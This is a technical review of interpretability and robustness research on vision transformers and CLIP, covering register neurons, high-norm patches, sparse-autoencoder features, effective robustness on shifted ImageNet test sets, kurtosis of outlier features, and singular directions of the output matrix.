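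To find such "register neurons" automatically, Jiang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the high-norm patches of many images and took the neurons with the highest averages. For each of these neurons, they then copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The large norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch, and they could arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. Random neurons given the same high activations had no such effect, so the effect depends on the direction in which register neurons write.

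The same method can move the outliers out of the image patches. Jiang and colleagues added one untrained, all-zero token and moved the register neurons' activity to it. This raised DINOv2's object-discovery score from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with registers. OpenCLIP's score barely changed, as with trained registers. Setting the neurons to zero without moving their activity reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on having these values somewhere.

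CLIP can misclassify an object when someone writes the name of a different object on it. Such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% after Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches containing the text. Painting over the text in the image reduced the success rate to 7.6%. The model had evidently lost what those patches showed, which agrees with the poor pixel reconstruction.

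### Are they massive activations?

A vector's norm does not determine how many of its coordinates are large. In a representation of width 1,024, if every coordinate has magnitude 1, the norm is 32. Raising a single coordinate to 150 increases the norm to about 153, and so does raising every coordinate to 4.8.

High-norm patches in the large CLIP and DINOv2 models are best described as patches that carry massive activations. Sun and colleagues found fewer than four extreme values per image, always in the same coordinates but on varying patches, and classified them as massive activations. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that the register neurons they examined in OpenCLIP all had large output weights in certain coordinates, such as 408 and 579. The same may not be true of every vision transformer with large norms. MAE, a model that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, had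 no massive activations in Sun and colleagues' test, but its coordinate 927 was large on all tokens, so that coordinate is an outlier feature.

As in Llama 2, the extreme values behave like constants. Setting CLIP's two largest values to zero at layer 13 greatly reduced its accuracy, while setting them to their averages made almost no difference.

Sun and colleagues also replaced entire registers, setting all four in every layer to their averages over 10,000 images, which removes any information about the current image. ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest DINOv2 model and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. They concluded that registers serve as fixed biases for attention rather than storing global information.

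The probing results are consistent with this, because a linear model can find the type of aircraft in a register even if the network never uses that information. The untrained register, for example, started as zeros, yet an ImageNet classifier trained on its final representation reached 84.5%, the same as for a high-norm patch. Attention must have brought in this information, as it might for any token with no content of its own to preserve. But Sun and colleagues measured only ImageNet accuracy, so other tasks may still depend on what registers store. They also replaced whole tokens only in models with registers. In ordinary CLIP they fixed just two values, so the rest of each patch could still carry information.

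### Sparse-autoencoder features

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, looked inside CLIP's patches with sparse autoencoders. A coordinate of a representation often mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the representation $v$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

$$v\approx b+\sum_j a_j\,d_j.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, $a_j$ is its activation, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training makes the sum as close to $v$ as possible while allowing only a few nonzero activations. For the base-size CLIP model, the collection had 24,576 features, 32 times the width, and an average of 30 were active on each patch.

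Instead of interpreting each feature from its top images, Ro and colleagues measured how much it depends on the rest of the image, in four steps:

1. Choose the five images that activate the feature most.
2. Make two crops of each image, shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and some of their surroundings differ.
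3. Map the feature's activation over the shared patches in each crop, and scale each map to add up to 1.
4. Calculate the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move the activation to turn one map into the other. Divide it by the diagonal of the shared area and average over the five images.

The result is the Contextual Dependency Score. In the base-size model, the two crops share a 13-by-13 grid of patches, with a diagonal of 18.4 patches. A feature that responds to a dog's ear in both crops scores about 0. If a feature's response shifts by three columns and four rows between crops, it moves 5 patches, or 0.27 of the diagonal, and scores 0.27. Most features had low scores, with separate peaks at higher values, so Ro and colleagues divided the features at 0.14 for this model.

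| Model | Features | Activation on normal patches | Activation on high-norm patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | High score | 1.66 | 83.45 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Low score | 31.51 | 10.39 |
| CLIP-L/14 | High score | 2.69 | 171.55 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Low score | 52.44 | 25.40 |
| CLIP-L/14, larger images | High score | 8.94 | 173.65 |
| CLIP-L/14, larger images | Low score | 50.89 | 89.31 |

In CLIP-B/16, the context-dependent features were about 50 times as active on high-norm patches as on normal ones. Representations with larger norms need larger activations, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the low-scoring features were less active on high-norm patches in the first two models. The larger-image version is an exception, and its high-norm patches seem to share local features with the surrounding background.

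The score measures whether a feature moves, which is only indirect evidence that it encodes global information. High-norm patches often move when the crop shifts, so any feature tied to them would score highly, even one that acted as a constant. Removing features is a more direct test. In CLIP-B/16, a linear classifier's ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.5% without the high-scoring features and fell to 64.9% without the low-scoring ones, so the classifier did not need the high-scoring features for this task. In the larger-image model, removing the low-scoring features raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, so the remaining features must have contained plenty of information about the image's category.

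Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, used sparse autoencoders trained on DINOv2 and reached a different conclusion. They found that features from high-norm patches mostly represented texture and background, and suggested that the patches hold this kind of information. But they used the small DINOv2 model, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers, and defined high-norm patches as the 2.37% with the largest norms. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the extreme patches in larger models.

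### Reading an attention map

A bright spot on an attention map may mark where the model stores information, or a constant used in computing attention, rather than image content that the model uses to classify the image. A classifier that attends to a patch of sky may therefore not be using the sky to recognize airplanes. When Jiang and colleagues moved such spots out of the image altogether, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy stayed the same (71.3% for the base-size model).

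One check is to measure the patch's norm, preferably before the last layer. Baxevanakis and colleagues found attention spots in the large DINOv2 model that did not have high norms at the output, and concluded that attention spots and high norms can occur separately. Jiang and colleagues found that norms in this model drop in the last layer, which may explain why the spots did not have high norms at the output.

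The spots can also mislead people about models that contain a vision transformer. In LLaVA, which answers questions about images, the language model gave extra attention to the high-norm patches it received from CLIP. Adding an untrained register removed these spots, and the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. For a question about the man closest to the camera, the cleaned map showed that the model had located the wrong person.

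Cleaner attention maps can be less accurate by some measures. Jiang and colleagues used attention maps to separate objects from background and scored the overlap with the correct outlines. Adding an untrained register raised the score from 34.7 to 40.0 for OpenCLIP and from 38.3 to 38.9 for DINOv2. The DINOv2 model trained with registers scored only 33.9, although it classified more individual pixels correctly.

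## CLIP: outlier features and robustness to changed image data

After its last layer, CLIP represents a whole image as a single vector, and in many versions of the model a few coordinates of this vector are much larger than the rest. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, found such outlier features only in models that hold up unusually well when the images change, for example from photographs to sketches. They suggest that checking for outliers could give an idea of how well a model will perform under changes that people cannot test in advance. These outliers are in the final image vector, unlike the high-norm patches that Jiang and colleagues moved around inside OpenCLIP.

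### Classifying images with captions

CLIP has an image encoder $f_v$ and a text encoder $f_t$, which turn images and captions into vectors of the same width. It learns from batches of images and their captions, collected from the web. For image $x_b$ with caption $t_b$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(f_v(x_b),f_t(t_b))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{b'}\exp\left(\cos(f_v(x_b),f_t(t_{b'}))/\tau\right)}.$$

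This term is small when the image vector is closer in direction to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second term compares each caption with the images in the same way, and training minimizes the average of the two. The temperature $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how much a small difference in cosine affects the loss.

To classify an image, one writes a caption for every category, such as "an image of a lion", and picks the category whose caption has the highest score:

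$$\text{score}_k(x)=\frac1\tau\cos\left(f_v(x),f_t(t_k)\right).$$

Suppose the temperature is 0.01 and the image has a cosine of 0.30 with the lion caption and 0.25 with the tiger caption. Dividing by the temperature gives scores of 30 and 25, and softmax then gives the lion a probability of 99.3%. Classifying images this way is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labeled examples of lions or tigers. The caption vectors stay the same for every image, so they work like the weight matrix of an ordinary classifier's last layer. Crabbé and colleagues could therefore compare CLIP directly with models trained on labeled images.

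### Five changed versions of ImageNet

ImageNet is a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories. Crabbé and colleagues measured robustness on the five test sets used by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the collection of the original test images, with small differences in how people selected them.
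- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of 200 of the categories.
- ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds, from unusual viewpoints and in unusual orientations.
- ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier, got wrong.

Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, whereas people do about equally well on both datasets. OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6 points.

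ImageNet-A behaves differently from the other four test sets. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among more accurate models, scores rose very quickly with accuracy. Its images are also bound to be hard for classifiers that resemble the ResNet-50, which may exaggerate CLIP's advantage. But Fang and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of some comparisons, and CLIP is still clearly ahead on the other four sets.

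### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on the original images usually does better on changed images too, so a high score on sketches does not by itself show that a model is robust. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the changed images, but it drops 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

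Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on changed images with the accuracy expected from its performance on the original test set. Across 78 standard ImageNet models, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly. The relationship is close to a straight line after applying the logit function, $\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, to both accuracies, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on changed images lies above this line.

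Crabbé and colleagues fitted the line to the average over all five changed sets. If $A$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $S$ its average accuracy on the changed sets, then

$$\text{ER}=S-\text{logit}^{-1}\left(0.76\,\text{logit}(A)-1.49\right).$$

OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet50 image encoder scores 60% on ImageNet. The logit of 0.6 is 0.405, so the line predicts a logit of $0.76\times0.405-1.49=-1.18$ on the changed data, or an accuracy of 23%. The model scores 44% there, so its effective robustness is about 21 points. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet labels scores 70% on ImageNet and 30% on the changed data. The line also predicts 30%, so this model has no effective robustness.

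The table applies the formula to other models with the same ResNet50 architecture. The last two columns are calculated from rounded accuracies, so they could be off by about a point.

| Training | ImageNet | Average of changed sets | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 60% | 44% | 23% | 21 |
| Same, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76% | 43% | 35% | 8 |
| CLIP, CC-12M | 36% | 27% | 13% | 14 |
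| CLIP, YFCC-15M | 32% | 18% | 11% | 7 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-Captions (titles only) | 25% | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| ImageNet labels | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on changed images exceeds the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy on those images. The CLIP model trained on CC-12M, a set of 12 million captioned web images, has 14 points of effective robustness but gets fewer of the changed images right than the ordinary classifier. Fine-tuning OpenAI's model barely affected its accuracy on the changed images, but lowered its effective robustness from 21 points to 8 because the model became much better at ImageNet, which raised the expected score.

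A model's effective robustness can even rise when its accuracy falls. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred wordings of CLIP's captions. Some raised effective robustness but lowered accuracy, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses would have had the same effect.

### Why CLIP is robust

CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in many ways, and Fang and colleagues investigated which of them explain its robustness. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs that came from Flickr, and called the resulting dataset ImageNet-Captions. They could then train CLIP on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels, using the same images. The CLIP models were no more robust than the classifiers, so learning from text is not enough to make a model robust.

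Language supervision doesn't seem to be necessary for robustness either. YFCC-15M contains about 15 million captioned photographs, also from Flickr. Fang and colleagues trained a model on the photographs without their captions, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on the changed sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

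The number of images doesn't explain the difference. When researchers randomly removed part of a training set, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed about the same. Taori and colleagues found that a ResNet101 trained on 300 million of Google's images had slightly negative effective robustness (−0.23 points). Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because of the images it was trained on, and that captions help indirectly, by allowing training on varied images that nobody has labeled.

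*CLIMP* (2026) disputes part of this. It replaces CLIP's usual networks with Mamba, an architecture that processes a sequence without comparing every pair of tokens. Its best version averaged 35.2% accuracy on a similar group of five changed sets, 2 points above the best transformer trained for comparison. On one of the sets, ImageNet-O, it also beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data, which the paper presents as direct evidence that architecture can matter more than the amount of data. But these are raw accuracies, and without effective robustness figures, one can't tell whether the new architecture is more robust or simply more accurate. More data of the same kind isn't expected to raise effective robustness anyway.

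### Kurtosis in 39 models

Fang and colleagues' result concerns the training data. Crabbé and colleagues wanted to know what the data changes inside the model. They compared 39 models with five architectures, two of them ResNets and three of them vision transformers:

- 16 zero-shot CLIP models trained on six large collections of captioned images, all of them robust
- the same 16 models after fine-tuning on ImageNet
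- 3 CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions
- 4 ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet

For each model, they ran the ImageNet test images through the image encoder and averaged the kurtosis of the final vectors. They used the definition of kurtosis that gives 3 for a Gaussian.

Many of the robust zero-shot models had a kurtosis well above 3, and every architecture had at least one such model. Fine-tuning lowered the kurtosis. The ordinary classifiers and the ImageNet-Captions models all had values of about 3. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that outlier features indicate robustness, since they found them only in robust models.

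Crabbé and colleagues believe they were the first to observe outlier features outside language models and transformers. Puccetti and colleagues had already reported two outliers in a vision transformer, so the finding in ResNets is the more novel part. CLIP's ResNets do use an attention layer at the end to combine the different parts of the image. This layer can't fully explain the outliers, because Crabbé and colleagues found none in ordinary ResNets that they trained with the same modification.

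The evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of models. The claim that fragile models lack outliers depends on the seven models in the last two groups, all trained on ImageNet images. The fine-tuned models aren't independent cases, because each began as one of the robust models. Some robust models also had no outliers, so a kurtosis of 3 is weak evidence about whether a model is robust.

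High average kurtosis also does not show what the large coordinates do. It would be high even if every image had a large value in a different coordinate, though Crabbé and colleagues noticed that particular coordinates stood out. A coordinate that is nearly constant across images would favor some categories by a fixed amount, much like the bonus for common words in Pythia-12b. Replacing each outlier with its average would show whether the outliers work this way, as it did for the massive activations in Llama 2.

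### CoCa before and after fine-tuning

Crabbé and colleagues repeated the test on CoCa, a related type of model that learns to write captions as well as match them to images. Both versions were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion captioned web images. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two figures using the formula and is not a reported result.

| CoCa model | Kurtosis | Effective robustness | ImageNet | Changed sets (calculated) |
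|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, zero-shot | 12.0 | 24 | 64% | 50% |
| ViT-B-32, fine-tuned | 3.6 | 14 | 76% | 49% |
| ViT-L-14, zero-shot | 15.5 | 34 | 76% | 69% |
| ViT-L-14, fine-tuned | 4.6 | 21 | 84% | 65% |

These outliers are modest compared with those in language models. A single coordinate about ten times the usual size can produce such kurtosis values, whereas kurtosis in the 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 was in the hundreds even without its first token. Crabbé and colleagues describe outlier activations in CLIP as typically several orders of magnitude above the average. That can be true of a layer where positive and negative values nearly cancel, because the average is then close to zero.

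Fine-tuning reduced both kurtosis and effective robustness, which is consistent with the proposed link between them. But the fine-tuned models still had 14 and 21 points of effective robustness with a kurtosis only slightly above a Gaussian's, so their low kurtosis was not a sign of fragility. The lower figure matched that of the zero-shot ResNet50 trained on CC-12M, and the higher figure matched that of OpenAI's zero-shot ResNet50.

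The calculated accuracies weaken the link further. In the smaller model, fine-tuning removed most of the excess kurtosis, yet accuracy on the changed images fell by only about one percentage point. The outliers tracked the gap between the two accuracies, which shrank mainly because the model improved on ordinary ImageNet images.

### Mixing two sets of weights

Fine-tuning compares only two points. To get a range of models in between, Crabbé and colleagues averaged the weights of each zero-shot CLIP model, $\theta_0$, with those of its fine-tuned version, $\theta_1$:

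$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The mixture is the zero-shot model at $\alpha=0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha=1$. The mixtures classify images surprisingly well. For the models trained on OpenAI's or LAION's data, kurtosis and effective robustness both fell gradually as $\alpha$ increased. For those trained on YFCC-15M and CC-12M, effective robustness peaked at about $\alpha=0.4$ and then fell, and the large change in kurtosis also came after that point.

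The second pattern is more interesting because two quantities can both change from start to finish without turning at the same point. However, the weight-mixing test can't distinguish a good indicator from a poor one. The number of encoded concepts followed effective robustness in the same way, but Crabbé and colleagues reject that number as an indicator because some fragile CLIP models also score highly on it.

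Higher accuracy on changed images did not always come with higher kurtosis. Many mixtures of the OpenAI and LAION models were more accurate on the changed sets than either original model, even though their kurtosis was lower than the zero-shot model's.

Fine-tuning changes much more than a few large coordinates. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP's final representations before and after fine-tuning using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical representations and isn't affected by rotation. The score was 0.40 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.83 when they averaged the old and new weights. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the zero-shot model. Only 19% of the features it found were still in use after fine-tuning, compared with 43% after averaging. So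 when kurtosis and robustness fall together, many other properties of the representation change too, and any of these might be more closely connected to robustness.

### A common cause in the training data

Crabbé and colleagues hypothesize that outlier features and robustness both come from training on data that is large and diverse compared with the test data. They don't argue that outliers make a model robust. In their comparison, only models trained on such data had outliers. They add that Sun and colleagues found massive activations in vision transformers trained on large, varied datasets but not in ones trained only on ImageNet.

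CLIP's loss and the optimizer explain the outliers less well. The ImageNet-Captions models learned from images and captions with the same loss but didn't develop outliers, so the loss doesn't produce them on its own. Adam is a leading proposed cause of outliers in language models, but Crabbé and colleagues trained their ordinary ResNets with AdamW and got a kurtosis of about 3, so the optimizer doesn't produce them on its own either. The team also used AdamW for fine-tuning, during which the outliers shrank. Adam could still align a large component with an axis once something else has created it.

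The common-cause hypothesis combines size with diversity, but only diversity has been shown to be linked to robustness. The models with outliers also differ in how long they trained, and both training time and learning rate affect outliers in language models. Removing a random part of a web dataset would help separate these factors, because effective robustness should stay the same. If kurtosis fell, it would depend on something that robustness doesn't depend on. Another good test would be to train CLIP on the full dataset with SOAP, an optimizer that reduces outliers in language models. The hypothesis doesn't predict whether a robust model would still have outliers under a different optimizer.

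Outlier features can appear without diverse training data. The small language model that Caples and Neuhaus trained with Adam had severe outliers, although it learned only from synthetic children's stories. This result counts against diverse data as a general explanation of outlier features. It doesn't contradict the findings about CLIP, because Caples and Neuhaus measured the residual stream rather than a final output.

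### Rotating images and captions together

One can show without any experiment that alignment with the axes doesn't make CLIP robust. Take a trained CLIP model and multiply every image vector $u$ and every caption vector $v$ by the same random rotation $R$. Rotation preserves lengths and dot products, so

$$\cos(uR,vR)=\frac{uRR^{\top}v^{\top}}{\lVert uR\rVert\,\lVert vR\rVert}=\frac{uv^{\top}}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\cos(u,v).$$

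Every score and prediction stays the same on ImageNet and on the changed sets, so effective robustness is also unchanged. But the large coordinates are now spread over the whole vector, and kurtosis falls to about 3. The model therefore no longer shows the proposed indicator of robustness.

A chosen rotation can instead raise the kurtosis. Suppose a model's image vectors have 512 coordinates and a kurtosis of 3, and all share a direction that accounts for 20% of their squared length. Rotating that direction onto an axis raises the kurtosis to about 22, higher than either CoCa model's, again without changing any predictions. Such a rotation could therefore make a fragile model look robust if its vectors share a direction like this.

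This doesn't refute the common-cause hypothesis, which concerns models as training leaves them. Ordinary training on diverse data might reliably put large components on the axes, so kurtosis could indicate robustness without affecting it. But kurtosis would then be informative only for models trained in the usual way, not for one that someone has rotated to make quantization easier.

Rotation also doesn't settle whether a large direction, on an axis or not, contributes to robustness. Centered kernel alignment falls during fine-tuning, which shows that fine-tuning does more than rotate such directions away from the axes. Crabbé and colleagues tried a measure that rotation doesn't affect, based on the singular directions of the classifier's weights. They don't consider it an indicator of robustness because it also found strong directions in the fragile ImageNet-Captions models.

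### Robust compared with what?

Effective robustness depends on which dataset is used as the reference for ordinary images. Taori and colleagues used ImageNet, which was reasonable because most of their models were trained on it, but CLIP was not. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tested how changing the reference dataset affects the results.

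They built a second reference set from YFCC, labeling its images by matching captions to ImageNet categories. With ImageNet as the reference, CLIP models trained on YFCC did better on ImageNet-V2 than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. When YFCC was the reference instead, the models trained on ImageNet seemed more robust. In each case, the models trained on the other dataset looked more robust because they scored lower on the reference set, which lowered the score expected of them on the changed images.

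Shi, Carlini and colleagues therefore predicted accuracy on changed images from both references at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two reference sets, the expected accuracy is

$$\text{logit}^{-1}\left(w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b\right),$$

where $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ come from fitting about a hundred models. They did the same with a reference set from LAION. For OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness over four changed sets fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. For CLIP models trained on YFCC, it fell from 2.6 to 0.8 in the models used for the fit. The prediction also became much more accurate. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation among the models in the LAION comparison, and the two accuracies together explained 98%.

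Shi, Carlini and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models aren't more robust than ordinary classifiers once one controls for both kinds of data. Some differences remained, such as the LAION models scoring 7.5 points above expectation on ImageNet-R and slightly below it on sketches and ObjectNet. The method also needs a reference set that matches each model's training data, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data is private.

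Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge this result and keep ImageNet as the reference, since CLIP's advantage there is beyond doubt. That is sensible for someone who has to pick a model by its ImageNet score and wants to know how it will do on sketches. But with both references, models with and without outliers would have about the same effective robustness, and kurtosis would mostly separate models trained on varied web images from those trained on ImageNet. This would be expected if the training data is behind both the outliers and CLIP's advantage, but it makes kurtosis a clue to a model's training data rather than to a general ability to handle unfamiliar images.

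### Other changes and newer models

CLIP's robustness advantage also depends on how the images change. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models, using labels that describe how each test image is unusual. The CLIP models were more robust than the ImageNet models on six of ten factors, including color, texture and small objects, but less robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects. Among CLIP models, those trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's data were more robust to unusual poses and backgrounds.

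A model has only one average kurtosis on ImageNet, so this number can't predict how the model's robustness varies from factor to factor. At most it could indicate average robustness over some mixture of changes. Crabbé and colleagues used a single mixture and leave changes outside the ImageNet family to future work.

A search of preprints from 2025 onward found no study that tests the link between kurtosis and robustness in newer image encoders such as DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP-style models from Google. *DINOv3* reports outlier features alongside high-norm patches but doesn't connect these features with robustness. A few coordinates have very large values that are consistent across images, and the final normalization layer scales them down. Since DINOv3 learns from varied web images without captions, it would be useful for testing whether diverse images are enough to produce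 the outliers seen in CLIP. The result could depend on whether kurtosis is measured before or after the final normalization layer.

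## Output-layer directions in CLIP and Llama: what they encode

CLIP's output matrix turns the final image vector into one score per category, so a large coordinate in that vector affects the prediction only if the matrix gives it enough weight. To find the directions that affect the scores, Crabbé and colleagues split the matrix into singular directions. These need not lie on any axis, so they can also reveal a large direction that kurtosis cannot detect because of a rotation.

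*Robust Multimodal Models Have Outlier Features and Encode More Concepts* (2023) treated outlier features, privileged directions and a large number of encoded concepts as signs of robustness. Its revised version, *Interpreting CLIP*, keeps only outlier features as a sign.

### Splitting the output matrix

Let $W$ be the output matrix, with one row per category and one column per coordinate, and let $h$ be an image's final vector. The scores are $Wh$. In zero-shot CLIP, the rows of $W$ are the caption vectors. Singular value decomposition writes any such matrix as a sum of simple parts:

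$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top},\qquad Wh=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}h)\,u_i.$$

The vectors $v_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the space of image vectors. Each has a corresponding vector $u_i$, with one entry per category, and a nonnegative singular value $\sigma_i$. The scores are the sum of the vectors $u_i$, each multiplied by $\sigma_i$ and by the image vector's component along $v_i$.

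A matrix for two categories and two coordinates shows that these directions can lie between the axes:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_1=(0.71,\,0.71),\ \sigma_1=4,\qquad v_2=(0.71,\,-0.71),\ \sigma_2=2.$$

The image vector (1, 1) lies along $v_1$ and gets the scores (4, 4), while (1, −1) lies along $v_2$ and gets (2, −2). The stronger direction raises both scores equally, so only the weaker one affects which category scores higher. A direction with a large singular value therefore has a large effect on the scores, but not always on the prediction.

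### The importance score

A direction could have a large singular value and still matter little if image vectors hardly extend along it. Crabbé and colleagues therefore multiply two quantities, the direction's share of all the singular values and its average absolute cosine with the vectors of $N$ test images:

$$\text{Importance}(i)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\cos(v_i,h_n)\right|.$$

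To compare models, they divide the largest importance score by the mean score. If a model has 512 directions with equal singular values, and its image vectors point in all directions equally, every direction has the same importance and the ratio is 1. If one direction's singular value is ten times the others' and its cosine with every image vector is 0.5, the ratio rises to about 124.

Rotating the representation doesn't change this ratio. If a rotation $R$ turns every image vector $h$ into $Rh$, the matrix has to become $WR^{\top}$ to give the same scores. Its decomposition is

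$$WR^{\top}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i(Rv_i)^{\top},\qquad \cos(Rv_i,Rh)=\cos(v_i,h).$$

A random rotation doesn't change the singular values, and it turns each direction together with the image vectors, so all the cosines stay the same. Unlike kurtosis, the ratio would therefore still show the dominant direction after the rotation.

Because the score uses absolute cosines, it doesn't distinguish constant directions from informative ones, any more than measures of size do for outlier coordinates.

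### Dominant directions in robust and fragile models

Almost all the zero-shot CLIP models had one direction with a much higher importance score than the rest, and some also had a few weaker privileged directions. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the models still had a dominant direction, usually with a lower score, even though their kurtosis had fallen close to 3. In the first version of the paper, ordinary ImageNet classifiers had no privileged directions. The importance score could therefore distinguish fine-tuned CLIP models from ordinary classifiers, while kurtosis could not.

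The ResNets trained on YFCC-15M did not follow this pattern. Fine-tuning made their dominant direction stronger, while effective robustness fell from 7 points to 1 in the ResNet50 and from 9 to 3 in the ResNet101. A CLIP model can therefore have a strongly privileged direction with almost no effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that these models were an exception because their zero-shot versions were so inaccurate, at 32% and 34% on ImageNet.

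The evidence from the fragile ImageNet-Captions models is less clear. The main text of the revised paper reports privileged directions in them, but an appendix says their importance scores include no comparable outlier.

A direction can also be privileged without producing an outlier coordinate. The first version tested the model that Fang and colleagues trained on YFCC photographs without captions. The model had privileged directions and 4 points of effective robustness, but its kurtosis was only 3.4. Its privileged directions presumably lie between the axes, or have large singular values without especially large projections. The importance score multiplies these two quantities, so we can't tell from a high score alone which explanation is right.

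### Removing 80% of the directions

To find out how many directions the models need, Crabbé and colleagues set the singular values in the output matrix to zero one at a time, starting with the smallest. This is nearly the same as removing the least important directions first, since the rankings by singular value and by importance have a correlation of 0.96. They could remove about 80% of the directions without substantially reducing accuracy or effective robustness.

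In the first version, Crabbé and colleagues took this as evidence that a small set of privileged directions explains why zero-shot CLIP is robust. For the revision, they repeated the experiment on fine-tuned models and ordinary classifiers, which could also lose 80% of their directions with little harm. This therefore seems to be a general property of image classifiers, and Crabbé and colleagues no longer count it as a sign of robustness.

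Differences appeared only when they removed more than 80%. The ordinary classifiers then lost accuracy faster than the CLIP models, and the zero-shot ResNet50 became more accurate than the ordinary one. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions distinguish between categories better in zero-shot CLIP than in ordinary classifiers.

That conclusion can't apply to the dominant direction alone. If only $v_1$ is left, every image's scores are a multiple of the same vector $u_1$, so all images with a positive projection get one category and all images with a negative projection get another. With 1,000 equally common categories, accuracy can't exceed 0.2%. In a model of width 512, removing 80% of the directions leaves about 100, plenty to tell 1,000 categories apart.

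The experiment also removes the dominant direction last, so it doesn't show how well the model would do without that direction alone. Like the stronger direction in the two-category example, the dominant direction might raise most scores by a similar amount and hardly affect the prediction. One could test this by checking whether the entries of $u_1$ are nearly equal, or by removing only $v_1$.

### Matching directions with concepts

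To find out what the directions encode, Crabbé and colleagues used Broden, the labelled image set earlier used to count concept detectors in AlexNet. For each concept, they took equal numbers of images with and without it and projected each image's final vector onto a singular direction. If the images with the concept have larger projections than those without it, the direction can be used to detect the concept.

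Crabbé and colleagues measured this with average precision. They ranked the images by their projection. For each image that contains the concept, they calculated the fraction of images up to that point in the ranking that contain it, then averaged these fractions. For example, with three images that contain the concept (+) and three that don't (−), the ranking + + − + − − gives fractions of 1, 1 and 0.75, which average 0.92. The ranking + − + + − − gives 1, 0.67 and 0.75, which average 0.81. With many images, half of which contain the concept, a random ranking scores about 0.5. They counted a concept as encoded if the score was at least 0.9, and report that a threshold of 0.85 led to the same conclusions.

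The table shows the best-scoring concept for the most important direction in several models, with its average precision.

| Model and training data | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | meshed, 0.92 | martial arts gym, 0.95 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | meshed, 0.95 | tennis court, 1.00 |
| ResNet50, OpenAI | knitted, 0.95 | mountain pass, 0.99 |
| ResNet101, OpenAI | moon bounce, 0.99 | flight of stairs, 0.90 |
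| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | temple, 0.97 | book stand, 0.97 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | jail cell, 0.84 | carousel, 0.98 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | ice cream parlor, 0.67 | zen garden, 0.95 |

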